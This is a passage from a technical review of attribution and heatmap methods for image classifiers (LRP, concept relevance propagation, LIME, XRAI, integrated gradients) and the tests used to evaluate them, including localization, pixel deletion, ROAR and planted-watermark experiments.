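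Bach and colleagues use the fine maps to see which visual cues a classifier responds to and the coarse maps to see which part of the picture it relies on most. For a classifier that recognized chairs, the coarse map was hard to read, but the fine map showed that most of the evidence came from the chair's own structure. The blobs in a coarse map take their shape from the receptive fields and spill over the object's edge wherever the fields do, so they don't trace the object's outline, though the map may look like a rough segmentation.

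### Following one channel at a time

A region's score shows where the relevance lies but not what the network recognized there. If a map highlights a bird's head, the cause could be the color of the eye, its shape, or a stripe beside it. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), introduced by Achtibat and colleagues, separates these possibilities by channel. A channel is a set of neurons in a convolutional layer that share weights and so respond to the same pattern at different positions.

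CRP runs LRP down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one or more channels, sets the rest to zero, and continues as usual. In the earlier notation, the message from neuron k to neuron j becomes

Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · δₖ · Rₖ,

where δₖ is 1 if k belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The result is a separate heatmap for each channel, and its total is that channel's contribution to the logit.

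If h₁ and h₂ in the example network are treated as two channels, LRP-0 gives the map (2, −1, 0) for h₁ and (0, 1, 1) for h₂. These sum to the ordinary map (2, 0, 1). The separate maps show that x₂ scores zero in the ordinary map because its scores of −1 and 1 cancel, which can't be seen from the ordinary map alone.

Achtibat and colleagues identify what a channel represents by collecting the images in which it receives the most relevance. Earlier work mostly collected the images that activate a channel most strongly, but a strongly active channel may matter little for the prediction or even be evidence against it. In one VGG-16 network, four channels responded to buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

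CRP can also be combined with regions in a "concept atlas", which divides the picture into superpixels, sums each channel's relevance within each superpixel, and labels it with the channel that scores highest. On a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, channels for a red spot and black eyes dominated the head, and two channels for dots covered most of the upper body. The researchers named the channels by interpreting the example images, so the names are less certain than the relevance scores.

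In another case, the heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a band with a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues found the channels most relevant in that band and switched off the top 20 one after another. The watermark had helped the prediction, but the network could recognize the safe without it. One of the channels also responded to watermarks in pictures of mops, screws and can openers. The network also used this channel for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so deleting it could harm legitimate predictions.

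A study of the method's usefulness recruited 25 people online for each explanation method. One of two networks had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and participants had to judge from the explanations whether the border affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
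| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the integrated-gradients maps barely helped, yet the people who saw them reported the highest confidence, about 77%. The CRP group saw example images as well as heatmaps, so the study does not show how much the separate heatmaps contributed on their own. This group also rated its explanations the least clear.

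CRP inherits the weaknesses of the LRP rules it uses. If it applies the z-plus rule in many layers below the chosen channel, the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved should also affect that channel's map.

### Concepts that span several channels

Because a network may not store each concept in its own channel, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) look for combinations of channels in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They insert a step that rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates and immediately back. This leaves the network's output unchanged but lets them measure relevance in the new coordinates, which they divide into groups called subspaces.

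Let a be the list of activations, and let c contain each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. If the columns of the matrix Uₖ span subspace k, its relevance is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc).

The subspace scores add up to the layer's total relevance. One of the paper's two methods finds the single subspace with the highest average relevance for a class. The other, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several subspaces. It looks for subspaces that each receive very high relevance on some images, while keeping overall relevance fairly balanced among them. Each subspace then gets its own heatmap, and under reasonable assumptions these heatmaps sum to the ordinary heatmap. Both methods also work with integrated gradients.

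For the class "basketball", DRSA produced four maps that highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, without using labels for these objects. To check that the maps pick out different evidence, Chormai and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches of all four maps in parallel and measured the area under the curve of the falling classifier score, where a smaller area is better. On VGG-16 with LRP, the area was 5.97 for the single ordinary map, 4.07 for four random subspaces and 2.81 for four learned ones. More than half of the improvement came from splitting the map, even randomly, and the rest came from learning the subspaces.

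A more practical test used a VGG-16 network that associates Chinese watermarks with the class "carton". One of the four subspaces captured the watermark. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of other objects, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting that subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8 points, but it requires knowing about the watermark beforehand and making such pictures.

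The choice of coordinates raises the same problem as the choice of regions. In the example network, the hidden units have activations (1, 2) and relevance 1 and 2. If we instead describe them by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, the formula assigns the full relevance of 3 to the sum and none to the difference. The sum's pixel map is (2, 0, 1), so x₂ is blank again. Both descriptions satisfy conservation, but the first shows two concepts on which x₂ has opposite effects, while the second shows a single concept that x₂ does not affect.

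### Regions before and after attribution

LIME fixes its regions before it queries the classifier. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that superpixel algorithms use neither the labels nor the network. This prevents anyone from adjusting the regions to suit the explanation, but the regions may not match what the network uses. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that superpixel algorithms divide images badly when another object partly covers the main one or when the image is noisy, and it lets users draw regions by hand.

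These choices can matter more than the choice of method. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compared combinations of segmentation, masking and scoring for methods that work from masked images. It found that how the attributions were calculated had a noticeably smaller effect than the segmentation, or than whether the method scored segments or pixels.

XRAI works in the opposite order from LIME. It computes integrated gradients for every pixel and then uses the scores to select and merge regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, give these steps:

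1. Segment the image six times, from fine to coarse, so that the result does not depend on one setting. Discard segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels, because the scores on the two sides of an edge often belong together.
2. Compute integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline to get a score Aᵢ for each pixel.
3. Start with an empty mask M. For each remaining segment s, compute the average score of the pixels it would add, gₛ = Σ_{i∈s∖M} Aᵢ / area(s∖M).
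4. Add the segment with the highest average to the mask. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

The ranking is the order in which segments enter the mask. (In their experiments, the researchers averaged over the whole enlarged mask instead of only the added pixels, though they say that averaging over the added pixels can do better.) Suppose the example image has the segments {x₁}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, and the pixel scores are (2, 0, 1). The first averages are 2, 1 and 0.5, so {x₁} enters first. Now {x₁, x₂} would add only x₂, with an average of 0, while {x₂, x₃} would add both its pixels, with an average of 0.5. So {x₂, x₃} enters next, and x₂ gets the same rank as x₃ although its own score is zero.

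Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that sums over regions are more reliable than scores for single pixels. They built functions of two pixels that peak at one point, where both pixels matter equally. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel a score of zero because of how the function behaved far from the peak, but the two scores always had the same sum. Completeness guarantees this only when the region is the whole image, so the evidence for smaller regions is empirical. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the scores for "cat" summed to a positive number inside the box around the cat and a negative number inside the box around the dog.

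The black and white baselines can cancel each other out, because a pixel's distances from them enter integrated gradients with opposite signs. In the example network, with pixels from 0 to 2, the mid-gray pixel x₃ scores +1 from black and −1 from white, so averaging the two maps leaves it with zero. The pair is meant to give every pixel an equal chance, since each pixel's two distances always add up to the same total, but in this case it only moves the blind spot from black to gray.

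The table gives XRAI's main results. In the sharpening test, the researchers start from a blurred image, sharpen the highest-ranked areas first, and record how much of the original class probability returns as the image gains information. The last column measures agreement with human outlines of the objects. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Method | Sharpening, ResNet-50 | Sharpening, Inception | Agreement with outlines |
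|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.709 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.710 |
| Random ranking | 0.445 | 0.278 | – |

XRAI clearly improves on the pixel scores it starts from, but Grad-CAM did slightly better on ResNet-50. The sharpening test also suits methods that select connected areas, because it measures information by the size of the compressed image file, and scattered sharp pixels compress badly.

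Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI as a layer on top of integrated gradients that makes the result easier to read without changing the attribution. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) notes that XRAI can use other attributions in place of integrated gradients. XRAI could therefore rank regions by LRP scores, which would give LRP explicit regions without a new propagation rule.

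On the skin lesions that Aksoy used, XRAI overlapped best with the outlines. Averaged over many cut-offs for what counts as highlighted, XRAI scored 0.184, LIME 0.141 and plain integrated gradients 0.061. On small lesions the scores fell to 0.106, 0.061 and 0.031. Using a single cut-off can reverse the ranking. At 0.7 of the maximum score, LIME led XRAI by 0.157 to 0.148, but at 0.3 LIME came fourth of seven methods. LIME's score was the same at every cut-off, as one would expect if its map only marked regions as selected or not.

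### How much relevance falls inside the box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used human labels to compare LRP rules. For each image, they divided the positive relevance inside the box around the labeled object by the positive relevance in the whole image. The baseline is a map with the same score everywhere, for which this ratio equals the fraction of the image that the box covers. They tested the rules on VGG-16 with 50,000 ImageNet images, and on CaffeNet, a shallower network, with about 10,000 PASCAL VOC images, many of which show objects of several classes. They counted an object as small if its box covered at most a quarter of the image.

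| Map | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small objects | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 0.714 | 0.397 | 0.532 | 0.307 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.710 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.212 |
| Alpha-beta with α = 1 in every layer | 0.699 | 0.306 | 0.403 | 0.163 |
| LRP-0 | 0.632 | 0.236 | 0.480 | 0.236 |
| Same score everywhere | 0.547 | 0.128 | 0.322 | 0.100 |

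The average ImageNet box covers more than half of the picture, so even a uniform map, which carries no information, scores 0.547. The methods differ more clearly on small objects, where the composite put about three times as much relevance in the box as the uniform map did, and LRP-0 put almost twice as much. On PASCAL VOC, a composite without the flat rule did slightly better over all objects, at 0.539, so the choice of composite mattered less than using one at all.

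The alpha-beta rule, applied in every layer, beat LRP-0 on ImageNet but lost to it on PASCAL VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor ImageNet result to gradient noise in the deeper network. They explain that the alpha-beta rule tends to highlight every object in the picture, which does not lower its share when only one class is present. A high share on single-object pictures therefore does not show that a map depends on the class.

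Guided backpropagation's share on ImageNet was within 0.004 of the best composite's, although Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. Objects usually have more edges than their backgrounds, so a map that mostly traces edges can score well here without explaining the prediction.

### When a map on the object is evidence

A high share of the attribution inside the bounding box is evidence of faithfulness only if the network used the object. For the boat classifier that relies on the water, an edge detector that traces the hull would score higher than a faithful map.

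Kohlbrenner and colleagues state this assumption and test it. They replaced either the box or everything outside it with the dataset's average color and measured the change in the correct class's logit. Covering the object lowered the logit more on both datasets, and the difference was especially clear for small objects. This is good support for the assumption, because a small object takes up much less of the picture than its background.

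But the check shows only that the object mattered more than the background on average. The correct share of relevance inside the box for a given picture is still unknown, and it is below 1 if the background contributed anything. When 60% of the composite's positive relevance falls outside the boxes of small objects, the map may be wrong or the network may have used the surroundings. The experiment makes it likely that the composite improves on LRP-0, which put a much smaller share inside the boxes, but a difference of one or two percentage points between composites is little evidence of which is more faithful.

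Some of LRP's inventors had earlier used almost the same measurement for the opposite purpose. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, and treated a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relied on context. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that statistically summarizes many small patches of a picture. The older classifier generally had higher ratios, particularly for boats and airplanes, where water and sky are good clues.

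One study assumes that the maps are faithful and draws conclusions about the classifier, while the other assumes that the classifier uses the object and draws conclusions about the maps. A single ratio cannot support both conclusions, so each study needs separate evidence for its assumption. When Bach and colleagues disturbed regions with noise, the older classifier's score fell faster if they started with the highest-scoring regions than if they followed a random order. They also caution that a box is a crude outline, since the box around a climbing airplane contains a lot of sky.

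Their pictures of horses show how a localization score can penalize the better explanation. The two classifiers recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. On one picture, LRP assigned the deep network's relevance to the horse, but nearly all of the older classifier's relevance to a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier's map changed completely and the deep network's map hardly changed. A localization test would have counted the older classifier's original map as a failure because the tag lay outside the horse, even though the map revealed that the classifier relied on the tag.

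## Tests that remove pixels and watch the prediction

Deletion tests, also called pixel flipping, compare a map with the classifier's behavior instead of with an outline drawn by a person. If the copyright tag produced the score for "horse", removing the tag should make that score fall sharply. A map that ranks the tag first would then do well on the test, even if it looks odd to a person.

### Removing pixels in order of their scores

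The test has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for one class and rank the pixels, or small regions, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixel or region with a filler and run the classifier again.
3. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier ones removed, and record the output each time.
4. Average the results over many images.

The faster the output falls, the better the ranking. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop over L removals:

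AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), with k = 0, …, L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. Other researchers report the area under the curve, for which lower is better.

The table applies the test to the example network without a bias, using black as the filler.

| Method | Scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Order of removal | Output at each stage | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0; integrated gradients, black baseline | 2, 0, 1 | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
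| LIME, black fill | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
| Flat rule | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | x₂, x₃, x₁ | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 1 |

The test penalizes the flat rule for ranking x₂ first, since removing x₂ alone changes nothing. It uses only the ranking, so it cannot show whether x₂ should score 0 or 0.5. It also cannot distinguish between three of the six possible orders, which all reach the best value of 1.5.

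### The first large comparison

Bach and colleagues had tried an early version of the test, flipping single pixels in black-and-white images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to color photographs. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colors and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.

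LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with LRP-epsilon slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution, which sends the output back through the network's filters and discards negative values at each ReLU, came second. Sensitivity maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having been trained on MIT Places, which makes its gradients less reliable on images from another source.

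These results do not compare LRP with LIME or integrated gradients, because neither of those methods had been published yet. The team included several of LRP's inventors, though they point out that the test does not rely on conservation.

AOPC depends on the images and the classifier as well as the map. It was higher on ImageNet than on the scenes, where there is evidence almost everywhere and removing a few squares has less effect on the prediction. In a separate experiment on small images, it also rose as the network's accuracy improved during training. AOPC values from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

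### A 2026 comparison of all three methods

*Playing the Network Backward* includes LRP, LIME and integrated gradients in one benchmark. It uses 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, each with an exact outline of the object. The table gives four of its measures for two convolutional networks:

- **Share on object** is the fraction of the map's total score, ignoring signs, that falls inside the outline.
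- The **pointing game** counts the pictures in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.
- **Pixel flipping** removes about 523 pixels at a time, fills them with the picture's average color, and averages the logit over roughly the first 5% of the image.
- **Patch removal** does the same with patches of 39 by 39 pixels, but continues until no patches remain.

Higher is better for the first two measures and lower for the last two.

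| Network | Method | Share on object | Pointing game | Pixel flipping | Patch removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LRP-gamma composite | 0.711 | 0.842 | 5.69 | 3.94 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-epsilon | 0.603 | 0.775 | 5.94 | 4.32 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.635 | 6.27 | 4.95 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.553 | 0.926 | 6.37 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.481 | 0.556 | 6.33 | 5.03 |
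| VGG-16 | LRP-gamma composite | 0.601 | 0.692 | 14.83 | 5.01 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-epsilon | 0.613 | 0.832 | 12.63 | 5.69 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 0.770 | 15.39 | 6.44 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.603 | 0.972 | 16.66 | 5.79 |
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 0.522 | 0.738 | 14.47 | 6.47 |

The best method depends on the measure. On both networks, some form of LRP scores best on every measure except the pointing game, where LIME does. The best LRP rule on VGG-16 also depends on the measure, with LRP-epsilon ahead at pixel flipping and the gamma composite ahead at patch removal. Integrated gradients never comes first among these methods, and on VGG-16 it does worse than the plain gradient at pixel flipping.

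LIME's lead in the pointing game comes mostly from how the test treats ties. All the pixels in LIME's top region share the highest score, and the test counts a hit if any of them touches the object. On ResNet-50, this region typically has more than 1,000 pixels. When the researchers scored a single random pixel from the region instead, LIME's result fell from 0.926 to 0.729 on ResNet-50, below LRP-gamma, and from 0.972 to 0.826 on VGG-16, about level with LRP-epsilon.

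The three methods also received very different amounts of tuning. The researchers chose settings using 50 other pictures, and the table shows the settings that did best on localization. LRP-gamma had 30 candidate settings. Integrated gradients had four, which all used a black baseline and differed only in the number of steps. LIME had one, with 80 superpixels and 1,000 masked copies.

The choice of settings can change the results considerably. Tuning LRP-gamma for deletion instead of localization improved its pixel-flipping result on VGG-16 from 14.83 to 12.66, a larger change than the gap between integrated gradients and LIME on the same test. Integrated gradients might also have done better with a different baseline, but the benchmark did not include one.

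The pixel-flipping test ranks pixels by absolute score, so it may remove strong evidence against the class early, which raises the logit and makes a correct map look worse. The tables don't include a random order for comparison, so they don't show how much better than chance a score of 6.3 is. LRP-gamma still has a fairly clear lead on ResNet-50, since its 95% interval for pixel flipping, 5.55 to 5.83, is well below those for integrated gradients and LIME. The intervals for integrated gradients and LIME overlap, so the difference between their scores, 6.27 and 6.37, means little.

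### Unfamiliar images, fill colors and step sizes

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a network's accuracy can fall just because the altered pictures are unfamiliar. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

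The fill color can also bias the test. Suppose the pixels in the example network range from 0 to 2. With a black fill, the black-baseline map has an AOPC of 1.5, while the white-baseline map (0, 0, −1) gets 1.5 or 1.25, depending on how the test breaks the tie between x₁ and x₂. With a white fill, the output rises as the test replaces pixels, and the white-baseline map does better, scoring −0.25 while the black-baseline map scores −0.5. Each map does at least as well as the other when the fill matches its baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues saw the same tendency with blurred baselines.

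The 2026 benchmark fills removed pixels with the picture's average color. Integrated gradients uses a black baseline instead, and LIME fills each region with that region's own average color. KernelSHAP used the same fill as the benchmark and the same superpixels as LIME. It did slightly better than LIME at pixel flipping on ResNet-50 (6.26 against 6.37) but no better on VGG-16 (16.68 against 16.66), so the matching fill gave it no consistent advantage.

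Small steps put region methods at a disadvantage. With 80 superpixels, an average LIME region has about 627 pixels, more than the test removes in one step. Every pixel in a region has the same score, so LIME doesn't rank the pixels within it. By the fifth step, the test has removed about four regions' worth of pixels. With LRP or integrated gradients, it can remove the same number of pixels from the most important spots anywhere in the picture.

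The results are consistent with this objection. On both networks, integrated gradients beats LIME at pixel flipping but loses to it at patch removal. However, patch removal also runs through the whole image instead of stopping after the first 5%, so step size may not be the only reason for the reversal.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR):

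1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average color.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images and measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. Repeat this five times for each method and percentage.
4. Compare the accuracy with that for two rankings that do not use the network at all, a random order and an edge detector.

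If a map has found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. The table shows their accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels removed, so lower is better. Birdsnap and Food 101 are collections of bird and food photographs.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
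| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 69.77 | 82.90 | 64.54 |
| Integrated gradients with squared SmoothGrad | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones, with a difference of 22 percentage points on Birdsnap. SmoothGrad made the ranking worse, but squaring the noisy maps before averaging them made it far better than a random order.

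The squared averages do better partly because squaring discards the sign of each score. A ranking by signed score removes the strongest negative evidence last, although a network trained on the damaged images can learn from it. Squaring puts those pixels near the top. Squaring alone made the basic methods slightly better than random, so it explains only a small part of the improvement. Hooker and colleagues do not have a full explanation for the rest, but they observe that the squared averages tend to remove whole objects, while the other maps remove scattered pixels.

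The ROAR paper did not test LRP or LIME, and it cautions against treating integrated gradients as representative of other attribution methods. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because each combination of method and percentage of pixels removed needs its own dataset and its own trained networks. The paper's experiments used 540 modified datasets, including some for a companion test that keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them.

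ROAR's main weakness is that it measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one the map explains. If a boat classifier relies on the water, a faithful map will mark the water as important, and ROAR will remove it. The new network can then learn to recognize the hull and stay accurate, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can keep accuracy high, which is partly why they vary the percentage of pixels removed. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network.

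In their own demonstration, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to disappear. From this, Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded the worst possible ranking. But all 16 features shared a random disturbance, and a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative ones to subtract it, like the second pixel in the example from Kindermans and colleagues. Removing them therefore took away something the original model used. Both results are correct, because the ordinary deletion test measures what that model uses and ROAR measures the information in the data.

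### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining can also make a precise map look bad. If a map picks out a bicycle exactly, replacing those pixels with a uniform color leaves a bicycle-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognize. Rong and colleagues (2022) call this class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Accuracy then stays high even though the bicycle is gone, so the map gets a poor score.

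Their correction, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each hole by interpolating from nearby pixels and adding a little noise. A separate network trained to tell original pixels from filled ones did much worse with this fill than with a fixed color. Different versions of the removal test also gave more consistent results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared eight attribution methods and found that the results with and without retraining agreed well enough to skip the retraining. ROAD can therefore test the original network, which avoids the main weakness of ROAR and takes much less computation.

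*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this fill works only for images, because it relies on neighboring pixels having similar values. It also describes training a stand-in classifier on images with each pixel masked with probability 1/2. The stand-in has then seen masked images in training, but the test again examines a different model from the one the map explains.

Pixel-removal tests still favor smooth maps, even with retraining or the new fill. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and that simply smoothing its maps closed the gap. In the same experiment, removing pixels according to the integrated gradients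 maps did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

The likely reason is that neighboring pixels carry much of the same information. If a test removes scattered pixels, a new network can infer them from their neighbors, and ROAD's interpolation restores them directly. When a map is blurry, the test removes whole patches, which leaves nothing nearby to infer them from. The poor ROAR results for integrated gradients may therefore reflect how scattered its top pixels are more than whether the network used them. For the same reason, LIME's connected regions would probably do well on such a test, although they do badly when a test removes a few hundred pixels at a time.

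### Questions that the scores cannot answer

All these tests compare rankings by their average performance. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a user can infer how a model behaves from its attribution scores at all. They prove that, for some common questions about a model's behavior, scores from complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing.

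For example, three small networks could each take a one-pixel image as input. All three output 1 when the pixel's value is 1 and 0 when it is black, but their outputs differ if the pixel becomes slightly brighter than 1.

| Network | Effect of a slightly brighter pixel | Integrated gradients, LIME | z-plus rule | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | output rises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | no change | 1 | 1 | 0 |
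| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | output falls | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires integrated gradients to give the pixel a score of 1 in every case, since that is the whole difference in output from the baseline. This score alone doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. LIME with a black fill doesn't show this either, because it compares only the full image and the black one. LRP-0 distinguishes these possibilities because it multiplies the local slope by a positive pixel value (each bias counts as an input), but the z-plus rule, applied below the output layer, doesn't distinguish them.

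The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. A user has to choose between two descriptions of how the output changes when one pixel varies within a given range and the others stay fixed. The user's worst-case accuracy for each description is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that fit it. However the user turns the scores into an answer, the two worst-case accuracies add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin already reaches with 1/2 for each.

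The proof requires the baseline's value for the pixel to lie outside the range in question, as it usually does with a black image. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behavior near the image with a piecewise-linear function elsewhere, a condition that large ReLU networks meet. One can then change the model near the baseline to give the pixel any desired score, without changing how the model behaves near the image.

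Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three questions:

- **Local sensitivity:** does a small change in the pixel affect the output? The plain gradient answers this correctly if the change is small enough, although complete and linear methods may not.
- **Recourse:** would raising or lowering an input increase the output? A loan applicant might ask this about income.
- **Spurious features:** does the output depend on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

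The theorem covers only integrated gradients. LIME does not satisfy completeness, and Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss LRP, whose scores can depend on how a network computes its function. The single-pixel example shows that LIME and LRP can still fail in the same way. The theorem also does not show that integrated gradients divides the output incorrectly. A score of 1 correctly describes the change from black to the image in all three networks, and the mistake is to read it as a prediction about brighter pixels.

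The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the recourse and spurious-feature questions on networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to guessing. On tables of data with fewer features, the other three methods sometimes did much better than integrated gradients. The version of LIME they tested added random noise to individual pixels, so the image result is little evidence about LIME with superpixels.

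The questions themselves still have answers, which a user can get by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L times the change in a pixel, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a range δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm and finds the effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five tests have about a 92% chance of finding the effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. This is too slow for searching a whole photograph, but a heatmap can suggest a few regions, which the user can then alter directly instead of inferring the effect from their scores.

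## Tests in which the right answer is known

Deletion tests rank maps but don't show which pixels a correct map would mark. Other experiments come closer to a known answer because the researchers plant a misleading cue, draw the scene themselves or cut connections inside the network. The husky and wolf study tested LIME with a planted cue, using a classifier that relied on snow. In the best-known success claimed for LRP, the cue was accidental, a copyright tag on pictures of horses.

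### The horse classifier and its copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues returned to the Fisher vector classifier that had relied on a tag in pictures of horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL VOC dataset had such a tag, which had apparently gone unnoticed for years. The paper compares the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

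The researchers tested the tag's effect by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognized a horse when they removed the tag, and it labeled a sports car in a meadow as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. A neural network trained for the same task gave almost the same output for the horse picture with and without the tag.

These edits are direct evidence about the classifier, and they would be just as convincing if someone had found the tag by chance. LRP showed the researchers where to look. The neural network, whose map had highlighted the horse itself, is a useful but slightly imperfect control, because the researchers applied different LRP rules to the two models. They used LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and the flat rule in different stages of the Fisher vector classifier, but the alpha-beta rule throughout the network.

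Since nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside and few between them.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues of the matrix that describes these links. A jump suggests how many groups are clearly separate.

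A person then looks at the groups. The horse pictures formed four. In one group the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The maps in the other two highlighted the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. These two groups probably formed because resizing the maps put the tag in different positions, so SpRAy might miss a cue that appears in a different place each time.

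SpRAy also showed that the neural network had learned to use image padding to recognize airplanes. The network needed square input, so the researchers had extended the pictures by repeating their border pixels, which usually added plain blue strips to airplane pictures. They had missed the network's use of these strips when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

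In both cases LRP pointed to something that mattered. Neither case shows how often it would also highlight a tag that did not matter.

### A watermark with three different roles

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, supply the missing comparison. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs, with a translucent watermark that played one of three roles:

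- **Informative:** 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the mark.
- **Uninformative:** half of the pictures of each animal had it.
- **Absent:** no training picture had it.

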